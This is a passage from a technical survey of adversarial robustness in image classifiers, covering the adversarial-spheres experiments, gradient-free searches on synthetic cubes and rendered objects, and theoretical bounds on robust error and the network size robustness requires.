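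A classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes no mistakes and gives every input a margin of 0.15. R_any is therefore zero for any ℓ2 budget below 0.15.

Their attack runs PGD for up to 1,000 steps of size 0.01 and stops at the first error. After each step, it rescales the input to its original length, which keeps it on its own sphere. The true label depends only on length, so every error the attack finds is a real misclassification. This attack always fails against the classifier that measures length, because that classifier makes no errors on either sphere.

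### A network whose boundary has a formula

Most networks have decision boundaries too complicated to write down. Gilmer and colleagues therefore included a simple one, which they called the quadratic network. It has one hidden layer of h units, and each unit squares its input. The network adds up the squares, multiplies the sum by a number w and adds a negative number b. If W is the matrix of weights from the input to the hidden layer, the score is

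score(x) = w‖Wx‖² + b

A positive score means the outer sphere. The singular value decomposition factors W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect vectors and Σ stretches each axis i by a factor s_i. U does not affect the length of Wx, so it drops out. With z = Vᵀx, which is the input in rotated coordinates, the score becomes

score(x) = w Σ s_i² z_i² + b

Setting the score to zero and dividing by −b gives the decision boundary:

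Σ α_i z_i² = 1, where α_i = w s_i² / (−b)

With positive α_i, this is an ellipsoid centred on the origin. On the inner sphere the z_i² add up to 1, so Σ α_i z_i² is a weighted average of the α_i. The network must keep this average below 1 at every point on the sphere. At a point on an axis, the average equals a single α_i, so no α_i may exceed 1. On the outer sphere the z_i² add up to 1.69, and the same reasoning requires every α_i to be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.592. The network is perfect exactly when every α_i lies between 0.592 and 1 (ignoring ties on the boundary).

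In 500 dimensions, a network with 1,000 hidden units can easily meet this condition, for example by making every α_i equal to 0.8. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network for a million steps, using 50 fresh samples in each, and it reached a perfect solution. The architecture, optimiser and loss were therefore all adequate in this case.

They then trained the same network on one million fixed samples. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, but most of the α_i were out of range. The text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, whereas a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. These figures may come from different runs. In either case the ellipsoid was badly warped along most of its axes, although the architecture could represent a perfect solution and the optimiser had found one with fresh data.

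In 2,000 dimensions, 1,000 hidden units are too few. W has only 1,000 rows, so at least 1,000 of the 2,000 stretching factors are zero, and so are the corresponding α_i. This proves that the failure is one of capacity, because it holds for every choice of weights. Ordinary testing would never reveal it. Gilmer and colleagues estimated the trained network's error rate at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

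The errors are nevertheless close to typical points. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a method for finding them when a classifier ignores some coordinates. The method starts with a point on the outer sphere, shrinks the coordinates the classifier uses until it predicts the inner sphere, and enlarges the ignored coordinates until the point is back on the outer sphere. For example, a classifier might use half of the 2,000 coordinates and predict the outer sphere when their squares add up to more than 0.65. The sum is about 0.5 for a typical inner point and 0.845 for a typical outer one, so errors are extremely rare. But moving a typical outer point by about 0.15 in this way reduces its sum to 0.65.

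### Starting from a perfect solution

Gilmer and colleagues also started the 500-dimensional network at a perfect solution and then trained it on the ordinary loss. Initially, the network gave points on the inner sphere a probability of 0.0016 of being on the outer sphere, and points on the outer sphere a probability of 0.9994. The loss was therefore slightly above zero, so training changed the weights. The average loss on test points fell while the worst loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

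The optimiser started with good weights, so it can't have failed to find them. It then moved to weights with a lower average loss, so the failure is an objective mismatch.

The mismatch probably comes from the fixed training set. Gilmer and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from the symmetry of the spheres. The score is linear in b and in the matrix wWᵀW, and cross-entropy is convex in the score. Averaging that matrix over all rotations replaces every α_i with their mean, and because the spheres are symmetric, convexity ensures that this cannot raise the expected loss. The loss over the whole distribution therefore favours equal coefficients, and the run on fresh data did end at a perfect solution. A fixed sample isn't perfectly symmetric, so unequal coefficients can fit it slightly better. The test loss can fall even as the boundary warps, because larger scores reduce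 the loss on almost every point.

### How wrong coefficients escape detection

A formula for the error rate explains why so many wrong coefficients produce so few errors. A random point on the inner sphere is z = u/‖u‖, where u has n independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The network mislabels it when Σ α_i z_i² > 1. Multiplying by ‖u‖² and rearranging turns this into

Σ (α_i − 1) u_i² > 0

Each u_i² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean μ = Σ(α_i − 1) and variance σ² = 2Σ(α_i − 1)². With many dimensions the sum is roughly Gaussian, which gives

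error rate on the inner sphere ≈ 1 − Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text misprints it, with the minus sign missing and σ in place of σ². For the outer sphere, replace α_i with 1.69α_i throughout and take Φ(−μ/σ) as the error rate.

For example, let 250 of the coefficients be 0.4 and the other 250 be 1.19, so that all 500 are out of range. On the inner sphere μ is −102.5 and σ is about 14.1, so a point must fall at least 7.3 standard deviations from the mean to be misclassified. The Gaussian approximation gives an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and nearly the same on the outer sphere, but it is poor this far into the tail. The exact error rate is about 10⁻¹⁸, which can be calculated because the share of squared length in either half of the coordinates follows a known distribution.

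The coefficients average 0.795, almost exactly halfway between 0.592 and 1. A typical point has nearly half its squared length in each group, so the coefficients that are too small offset those that are too large. An attacker can undo this balance by shifting length from one group to the other. Moving a typical inner point by only 0.27 is enough to produce an error. Random sampling would practically never find such an error, so even a very large random test set can't replace a search.

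### The ReLU network

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a more conventional network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each, on 50 million distinct points from the 500-dimensional spheres. Its loss on new points fell below 10⁻⁹, and it correctly classified all 20 million test points, 10 million from each sphere. With 95% confidence, the error rate on each sphere is therefore below about 3 in 10 million.

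The attack still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart. PGD can miss the closest error, so the true mean distance may be smaller.

Plots of two-dimensional slices showed why random testing had missed the errors. In a slice along two random directions, the decision boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between the spheres, but it was badly distorted in slices that contained a direction found by the attack. In one slice with two such directions, the network assigned the whole outer circle to the inner sphere.

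With the same training, the attack found no errors when the data had fewer than 100 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 in 500 dimensions. Raising the dimension makes the task harder for a network of fixed size and also makes the samples sparser, so this comparison does not isolate a cause.

The study does not show whether limited capacity or training caused the ReLU network's errors. The quadratic network can classify the data perfectly, but it has a different architecture. Gilmer and colleagues did not find weights that give a ReLU network of this size zero errors, or prove that no such weights exist.

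A later experiment on similar spheres points towards training as the cause of the errors. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, used radii of 1 and 1.11 and studied an error that Nagarajan and Kolter had reported in 2019. Rescaling a training point to the other sphere changes its true label, but the network may still predict the old one. A ReLU network without biases (the constants added to each unit's input) has to make this mistake, because multiplying its input by 1.11 multiplies its score by 1.11 and leaves the sign unchanged. Bachmann and colleagues increased the starting value of the output bias in a network with two hidden layers of width 1,000. This removed the errors without any change in width or sample size, so the architecture was already able to classify those points correctly. But their test points lie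 on the opposite sphere from the originals, whereas Gilmer and colleagues looked for errors on the same sphere. Bachmann and colleagues also trained on squared error. Their result makes a training failure more plausible for Gilmer and colleagues' network but doesn't prove it.

The data contain enough information to learn a robust classifier by other means. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, link any two training points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2. In high dimensions, two inner points are almost always about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84. The inner points therefore form one fully linked cluster, while the outer points have no links. A new point can be classified by its links, even after a small perturbation.

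Garg and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this method classifies all but a tiny fraction of points robustly after training on a modest sample. For these radii, their theorem covers perturbations only up to 0.0375, well below the 0.18 at which the ReLU network typically failed, so it doesn't show that their method would be more robust than the network. They also note that copying the label of the nearest training point fails on the outer sphere, because outer points are usually closer to inner points than to other outer points.

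### Error rate and distance to the nearest error

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on these spheres even a low error rate forces errors to lie close to typical points, whatever the classifier. Let E be the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere, μ(E) the share of the sphere that it covers, and d(E) the average distance from a random point to E. The theorem gives an upper bound on d(E) that is proportional to

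Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The expression itself is a good approximation to the largest possible d(E).

The first step of the proof is to find the arrangement that puts errors of a given total size as far as possible from everything else. By a known result in geometry, this is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. The second step is to calculate how far a cap is from a typical point. In n dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all of the sphere lies in a thin band around the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins about 2.33 standard deviations from the equator. This distance is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and about 0.01 in 50,000.

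The limit on this distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.21. There is no limit when the error rate is zero, which is how the quadratic network trained on fresh data could be perfect. The theorem therefore does not establish whether capacity or training is the cause. Explaining why a network lacks robustness on the spheres requires explaining why it still makes any errors.

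Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 real networks, trained in 500 dimensions, with the theoretical limit. They trained the quadratic network, the two-layer ReLU network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters, each with five amounts of data and four random starts. They measured the error rate and the mean distance several times during training. All three architectures stayed close to the limit. But the comparison covers only networks that made errors on a million random points, and many dropped out later in training because they no longer made any.

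The two-layer network from the main experiment falls short of the theorem's limit. With an error rate below 3 in 10 million, the theorem would allow a mean distance to the nearest error of at least 0.22, but the mean measured with the attack was 0.18. If the network's errors had formed a cap at that measured distance, nearly 300 of the 10 million test points from the inner sphere would have been errors, but none were. The errors therefore lie closer to typical points than their rarity requires, and the geometry of the sphere explains only part of the network's lack of robustness. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes that when the ordinary error rate is this small, the geometric argument may give only a weak lower bound on robust error.

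The theorem also depends on each class being spread evenly over a sphere. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) considers two classes concentrated in different regions of a single sphere, where a flat boundary between them is quite robust.

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a similar theorem could hold for MNIST. They defined a region containing the 1% of images farthest along the direction in which the images vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from an image to this region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the figures were 1.4% and about 5.0. An error rate near 1% on MNIST therefore doesn't mean that errors must be close, and the ordinary network could have been far more robust without becoming more accurate.

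Newer measurements also cast doubt on the assumption that classes are evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real image classes occupy a smaller part of the input space as resolution rises, yet attacks on networks become easier. They leave open whether the data or the architectures cause this.

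### Searching without gradients

The attack on the spheres follows the gradient of the loss. Madan and colleagues report that in-distribution searches of this kind work only above about 60 dimensions. They wanted to test networks on data with fewer dimensions, including scenes described by a handful of camera and lighting settings. Their method, CMA-Search, uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which needs only the network's outputs. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the algorithm. Each round of the search has three steps:

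1. Sample a set of candidates from the Gaussian distribution m + σN(0, C). Here m is the centre, σ the step size, and C a covariance matrix that sets the shape and orientation of the cloud of candidates. In the first round m is the original input and the cloud is round.
2. Run the network on every candidate. If it mislabels one, return that candidate and stop. Otherwise rank the candidates by the probability that the network gives to the correct label, lowest first.
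3. Move m to a weighted average of the best candidates, with the largest weight on the best one. Adjust C so that the next cloud extends further in the directions where the best candidates lay.

Adjusting C matters when the probability falls quickly in some directions and slowly in others. For a function shaped like a stretched bowl, Hansen takes the ideal C to be proportional to the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. The cloud is then long in directions where the function changes slowly and narrow in directions where it changes quickly.

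CMA-Search accepts only errors inside the range the training data came from. Madan and colleagues stop it after 1,500 rounds on simple artificial data and after 15 on rendered scenes, but they state no maximum distance. Their attack rate is therefore not a robust error at a fixed distance budget, and two networks with the same attack rate may have errors at very different distances.

### Two separated cubes

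Madan and colleagues' simplest data have two classes, each a cube in D dimensions. Every coordinate is uniform between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on training sets of different sizes and attacked those with more than 99% accuracy on new points, apart from a few trained on very small sets. For each network they started the search from 1,000 correctly classified points and repeated this ten times.

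The attack rate stayed near 1 until the training set was very large. In 20 dimensions, some networks became robust with 100,000 points. In 100 dimensions this took almost 100 times as many points, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million were not enough. The average distance to the errors grew with the size of the training set. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions left the attack rate at 1.0.

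These results suggest a shortage of data, but the design does not separate the amount of data from the amount of training. Every network trained for 100 epochs in batches of up to 64,000 points. A network with 100,000 points therefore had two batches per epoch and only 200 weight updates in total, while one with 10 million points had about 15,700. The larger sets may have helped partly because the networks trained for longer. Testing this would require keeping the number of updates constant while varying the number of points, or drawing fresh points at every step as Gilmer and colleagues did.

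The networks for 20, 100 and 500 dimensions all had enough capacity to be robust, even where no training set was large enough to produce robust weights. The plane on which the coordinates add up to 15D separates the cubes. The nearest corners, (10, …, 10) and (20, …, 20), are each 5√D from this plane, so every point of either class has an ℓ2 margin of at least about 22 in 20 dimensions and 112 in 500. A ReLU network can represent this classifier by passing the sum of the coordinates through two units per layer, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, and all these networks were wide enough to do so.

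### What the initialisation experiment shows

Madan and colleagues' networks varied greatly in robustness even with the same amount of training data. The robust network in the retraining experiment described earlier was trained on the 20-dimensional cubes. Retraining with new starting weights gave an average attack rate of 0.99, while retraining with a new order of training steps or new data gave 0.22 or below. Repeating only the search on the original network gave 0.14, so even this network had errors near some points.

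The architecture and the 100,000 training points could therefore produce a far more robust network than they did from most starting weights. The standard deviation across new starts was only 0.03, so the original network must have had unusually favourable starting weights.

The starting weights may have mattered so much because the training run was short. Two hundred updates at a learning rate of 0.0001 may leave the weights close to where they began. The order of the data had little chance to affect the result, because each update averaged over tens of thousands of points. With smaller batches and longer training, the order might matter more and the starting weights less.

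This could be optimisation failure or objective mismatch, depending on whether the robust network also had the lowest training loss, which Madan and colleagues do not report.

### Are the points close to the true boundary?

Madan and colleagues attribute the errors to the geometry of the data. They argue that most points in high dimensions lie close to the true boundary between the classes, so a network that places its boundary slightly wrong mislabels points near almost every input. A poorly regularised network, they say, would instead have isolated spikes of error throughout each class. As evidence, they present two-dimensional plots that each run from a correctly classified point towards the error that the search had found. In every plot, the errors formed one connected region next to the network's decision boundary, with no isolated spikes.

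The geometry of the cubes does not support this account. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 150 from the separating plane, and no point is closer than 50. Two random points of the same class are only about 82 apart. A network whose boundary stays less than 50 from the plane therefore makes no in-distribution errors.

The points lie close to the faces of their cubes, but nothing in the data forces a classifier's boundary to run along those faces. With 100 coordinates, at least one is likely to be near the end of its range, and the average distance from a point to the nearest face is only 0.1. A classifier whose boundary followed the faces of a cube would be correct on all the data, but a slight displacement would then create errors near most points. The space just beyond the faces is empty, however, and the gap between the cubes leaves room for much safer boundaries. The plots can't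 show whether the data makes errors near the points unavoidable, since we would expect errors next to the network's own boundary wherever it lies.

On the cubes, the errors depend on which boundary training finds among the many that fit the data, which depends on the starting weights and the biases of gradient descent. The account fits the spheres somewhat better, because every point is only 0.3 from the other class. Even so, the quadratic network made no errors when trained on fresh samples.

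### Rendered objects

To test realistic images with a known distribution, Madan and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of objects. They used 11 categories with 40 models each and made 1,000 images of every model, 440,000 in all. Ten numbers describe the camera's position, the point it faces, its tilt and its field of view. Eleven more describe each light, and a scene has up to four. Every object had the same plain material and every image the same background, so colour and scenery could not reveal the category.

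The camera and lighting settings for the training and test images came from the same distributions. CMA-Search then changed either the camera or the lighting of a correctly classified image, within the range used in training. For ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, changing the camera produced an error in 71% of cases, and changing the lighting did so in 42%. In the successful searches, the camera position changed by an average of 1.83% of the available range, and the lighting by 6.52%.

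| Network | Accuracy on test images | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The last three networks are transformers, and the first two have modifications that make them less sensitive to shifts of the image. The less accurate networks were generally easier to attack by moving the camera. All seven make many ordinary mistakes, unlike the networks trained on spheres and cubes. ResNet18 already misclassifies a quarter of random views, so it is less surprising that a search can find an error close to a view it classifies correctly.

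Madan and colleagues see these results as further support for their account of the true boundary, but they could not repeat their plots on the images because the transition between two object categories is hard to define. The results rule out a difference between the training and test distributions as the cause, but not reuse of training images, since each network trained for 50 epochs on a fixed set. Some views may also be impossible to label, such as those of a poorly lit object from an uninformative angle.

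Madan and colleagues also applied the search to ImageNet photographs, using a second network to generate views from slightly different camera positions. They found errors in ResNet18 and OpenAI's CLIP model, but the generated views may not belong to the distribution of real photographs.

For the spheres and cubes, a short calculation shows which architectures can represent a robust classifier. No comparable calculation exists for ResNet18 and the rendered objects, so the errors on these images could come from training or from a lack of capacity.

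## What can be proved about whether a robust classifier fits the architecture

A proof can show that some choice of weights makes an architecture robust, or that none does. Such proofs address whether the data allow a robust classifier at all, how large a network must be to represent one, and whether some designs cannot represent one at any size.

### Classes that stay apart

Two inputs with different labels conflict if they lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other. If a dataset has no conflicts, some classifier is robust on all of it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a distribution r-separated if inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Their datasets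 include Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

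The smallest distance exceeds twice the budget in every row. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few images to get this result. For example, one SVHN image appears twice in the training set with different labels, and no classifier can be right about both copies. They removed three of the 73,257 SVHN examples.

If the classes are separated by more than 2r, some classifier makes no errors even when an attacker can move each input by up to r. Let X_i be the set of all inputs that class i can produce. The classifier measures the distance from an input to each X_i and returns the class with the smallest distance. Suppose an attacker moves an input x from class y to x′, at most r away. The distance from x′ to X_y is at most r, because x is in X_y. The distance from x′ to any other class is more than 2r − r = r, so the classifier still returns y.

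X_i is unknown when only a finite sample is available. Replacing it with the training points of class i gives the nearest-neighbour rule, which may be inaccurate on test points. The last column of the table shows that no CIFAR-10 test image lies within 0.22 of a training image from another class, but the nearest training image from its own class may be further away than the nearest one from another class.

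The distance-based classifier is not a trained neural network, so Yang and colleagues also checked whether standard architectures could be as robust. They trained networks with access to the test images and reached robust test accuracies of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network was a wide residual network (WRN-40-10). Adversarial training of the same architecture on only the training images gave a robust accuracy of 93.45% on those images and 43.51% on the test images. Insufficient capacity therefore cannot explain the errors on these test images, unless the attack was too weak to reveal the errors of the network trained with access to them. Yang and colleagues used ten-step PGD in their main experiments, and a stronger attack would probably lower all these figures. The experiment also does not show whether any weights would make the network robust on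 further images.

### The lowest robust error of any classifier

When a dataset contains conflicts, the lowest possible robust error depends on which images conflict, not just on how many conflicts there are. If one image of a cat conflicts with ten images of dogs, a classifier can accept an error on the cat and label all the dogs robustly, so the ten conflicts cause only one error.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found an exact formula for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here, moving probability from an input in one class to an input in the other costs nothing if the two conflict, and 1 per unit if they do not. If C is the lowest total cost, then

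R_any = (1 − C) / 2

For a finite sample, the optimal plan pairs up as many conflicting images as possible, using each image once. Suppose that each class has 100 images and that the most pairs that can be formed this way is 10. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each pair, so it makes at least 10 errors on 200 images, or 5%. The formula also gives 5%, because C is 0.9. By a classical theorem about matchings, there is a set of 10 images whose removal leaves no conflicts, so a distance-based classifier can reach 5%. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* proves similarly that, for distributions whose classes do not overlap, the lowest robust error is the smallest share of probability that one must remove to leave the classes twice the budget apart.

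Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case of two Gaussian clouds with opposite means. If each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the best ℓ∞ attack moves each coordinate of the mean towards zero by up to the budget. The lowest robust error is 1 − Φ(α), where α is the length of what remains of the mean. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 2 and 400 others have a mean of 0.1. Without an attack, α is about 2.83 and the error is 0.23%. With a budget of 0.1, the 400 small coordinates become useless and the large one falls to 1.9, so no classifier can have a robust error below about 2.9%. A linear classifier that uses only the large coordinate reaches this limit, so a more complex architecture could not improve on it.

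For real images, Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound on 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the classes were so well separated that the bound was of little interest. Under ℓ2 budgets, adversarially trained networks had errors above the bound, and their training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated of the three, since the bound reached the level of guessing only at a far larger budget than for the other datasets. Overlap between the classes is therefore unlikely to explain why training failed so early on CIFAR-10.

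With three or more classes, the lowest achievable error can depend on more than which pairs of inputs conflict. Suppose that three equally likely images from different classes conflict with one another. If a single point lies within the budget of all three, the attacker can move every image there, and no classifier can have an error below 2/3. If each pair shares a point but all three do not, a classifier that picks at random between the two candidate labels has an error of only 1/2. A classifier that always gives the same answer at a given point can still classify at most one of the three images correctly under attack.

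*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the bound to such cases. They computed it for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships. At an attack budget where the bound was close to zero, a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES had an error of about 0.6, barely better than the 0.67 expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues concluded that either the architecture or the optimisation could be responsible. The bound covers every possible classifier, so it rules out the data as the cause but cannot show whether the architecture or the optimisation is at fault.

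Further work bounds the loss used in training. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) gives the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach under attack, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers many classes and other losses. These bounds can reveal an objective mismatch, where a network's loss under attack is close to the lowest possible loss but its robust error is far above the lowest possible error. With cross-entropy, this can happen only when the data contain conflicts. Without conflicts the lowest possible cross-entropy is zero, and a cross-entropy near zero forces the error towards zero too.

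### Separation in a sample and in a distribution

A sample can be well separated even when its classes overlap completely. Suppose the 10,000 random points on the 500-dimensional sphere, whose closest pair was 1.25 apart, are labelled by coin toss. A distance-based classifier is robust on this sample to perturbations of size up to 0.6, but every classifier is wrong half the time on new points.

The transport bound has the same bias. The best classifier for the whole distribution can also be used on the sample, so the lowest error on a sample is, on average, no higher than R_any. A positive bound on a sample is evidence that some robust error is unavoidable, but we can infer very little about the distribution from a bound of zero.

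Yang and colleagues have some evidence that image classes are separated. When they gave the images random labels, the smallest distances between classes were shorter than with the real labels, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the separation. Also, none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lay within 0.062 of a training image with a different label. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.03% of new images from the same source would do so. But new images could still lie that close to differently labelled images outside the 50,000 in the training set. Yang and colleagues note that the classes may come close together in rare images missing from the test set.

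*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) studies how the lowest robust error on a sample approaches its value for the distribution. In one example, three points from different classes have neighbourhoods that touch at a single point. Moving one of them away, however slightly, leaves only the other two in conflict. If the three points are equally likely, the lowest robust error then falls from 2/3 to 1/3. An estimate from a sample is therefore fragile when many distances between points are close to twice the budget.

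Wrong labels can create conflicts even between classes that are far apart. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that, under certain conditions, any classifier that fits all the training labels will fail under attack. For example, suppose the data lie in 100 balls of radius 0.1, each with 1% of the probability and a single true label, and 1% of the training labels are flipped at random. With about 76,000 training points, the chance is at least 95% that every ball contains a mislabelled one. In that case, any new point is within 0.2 of a training point with the wrong label, so a classifier that fits every training label has 100% robust error at a budget of 0.2, regardless of its architecture.

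Some robust training error may therefore be desirable. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained networks did not fit some of them. Those networks also failed to fit unusual images with correct labels, so one would have to inspect the errors to tell the two kinds apart.

### How many parameters robust memorisation takes

An architecture memorises n points if, for every assignment of labels to those points, some choice of weights fits the labels. Robust memorisation also requires the network to give the correct label everywhere within each point's perturbation budget. This is possible only if no input lies within the budget of two points with different labels.

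A ReLU network can robustly memorise points under an ℓ∞ budget by computing distances:

1. Store each training point p in the weights. Two ReLU units compute the absolute difference between one coordinate of the input and the same coordinate of p.
2. Find the largest of these differences, which is the ℓ∞ distance to p. The larger of two numbers a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), so repeated comparisons are enough.
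3. Find the nearest stored point in each class by similar comparisons, and return the class with the smallest distance.

The network needs a few parameters for each coordinate of each stored point, so its size is proportional to nd for n points with d coordinates. *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) also constructs networks with on the order of nd parameters, for every budget below half the separation.

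Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that a class of functions needs a VC dimension of at least order nd to robustly memorise any n points in d dimensions under an ℓ2 budget. The VC dimension measures capacity as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Ordinary memorisation is possible with a VC dimension of order n log n and only about n parameters.

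The factor d arises because a single ball can contain up to d of the points to be labelled. Place one point on each of the d coordinate axes, at distance t from the origin, and let s be any list of labels for them, each +1 or −1. If t is just above ε/√d, the ball of radius ε around ts contains all the points labelled +1, and the ball around −ts contains all those labelled −1. The two centres are slightly more than 2ε apart, so a class that can robustly memorise any two points that far apart can label these d points in any way. With n/2 such groups placed far apart, a class that can robustly memorise the n centres can label all nd/2 points in any way.

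The two balls almost touch in this argument. Let q be twice the budget divided by the distance between the centres. The same construction handles only about 1/(1 − q²) points per pair, which is 50 at q = 0.99 but only one at q = 0.7, no more than ordinary memorisation provides. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) bounded the number of parameters needed over the whole range of q. They found that robust memorisation needs about as many parameters as ordinary memorisation when q is small, and more as q increases. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget, q is 0.062/0.212, or about 0.29. The lower bound uses the ℓ2 norm instead, but the image classes are clearly not in the nearly touching case.

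In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) studied a stricter requirement, that a network fit noisy data with a score that changes slowly everywhere. The score's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which it changes as the input moves. Suppose a network has p parameters of moderate size and fits the labels of n training examples, each with d input dimensions, more closely than the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for a broad class of high-dimensional distributions, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p). The network therefore needs about nd parameters to keep the constant from growing with n and d.

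CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so nd is about 154 million. The bounds then give the following rough sizes, ignoring constant factors that the theorems leave open:

| Requirement | Approximate number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Fit any labels, without robustness | 50,000 |
| Reach a VC dimension of nd with 28 layers | 400,000 |
| Fit noisy labels with a slowly changing score | 154 million |
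| Store every image and compute distances | a few times 154 million |

The second row uses a known result, cited by Gao and colleagues, that a ReLU network with W parameters and H layers has a VC dimension of at most order HW log W.

A WRN-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, roughly 90 times the figure from the VC bound and a quarter of the 154 million from the smoothness bound. Neither comparison shows whether the network can be robust on CIFAR-10. The VC bound is a condition for memorising every possible set of separated points under every labelling, while CIFAR-10 is one set with highly regular labels. Under the smoothness bound, the shortage of parameters might only double the Lipschitz constant, since √(154/36.5) is about 2. The network's score can also change quickly in some places without a decision boundary lying close to the data. The WRN-40-10 that Yang and colleagues trained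 has about 56 million parameters, also below 154 million, and still withstood their attack on 93% of the training images.

Gao and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network has robust weights close to its random starting weights. Their estimate of the required width grows exponentially with d, so they offer it only as qualitative guidance.

### The size needed for robustness on new points

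Robust memorisation concerns only the training points. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that robustness on new points can require far more parameters. For n separated training points in d dimensions, about nd parameters are enough for zero robust training error. But for some separated distributions, low robust test error requires exponentially many parameters in d, even if a linear classifier has perfect ordinary accuracy. When the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the required number is exponential in k instead.

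An example by Nakkiran shows how this can happen. An input consists of a list z of random bits and one extra coordinate. The label is g(z), where g is a complicated function, and the extra coordinate encodes the label as 0 or ε. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra coordinate. An attacker with budget ε can erase this information, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. It can undo any small change to the bits by rounding them.

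A robust classifier can be no simpler than g. A k-bit input has 2^k possible values, so an architecture that can represent every g needs a VC dimension of at least 2^k, which is about a billion for 30 bits. Nakkiran thinks functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a more realistic g might still be too hard for networks of the size in use.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses a similar construction to prove a limit on learning. For any training set size, there is a family of distributions that each allow a perfectly robust classifier. An algorithm can always learn a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. The training points reveal g only for the bits they contain, so unlimited capacity would not help. On such data, a small network trained on a small sample has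 both a capacity error and a finite-data error, and removing only one leaves it vulnerable.

### Designs that cannot be robust at any size

Adding parameters does not help if the architecture cannot represent any robust decision boundary. The linear classifiers in Nakkiran's earlier example fail for this reason, and so does the spheres network with too few hidden units.

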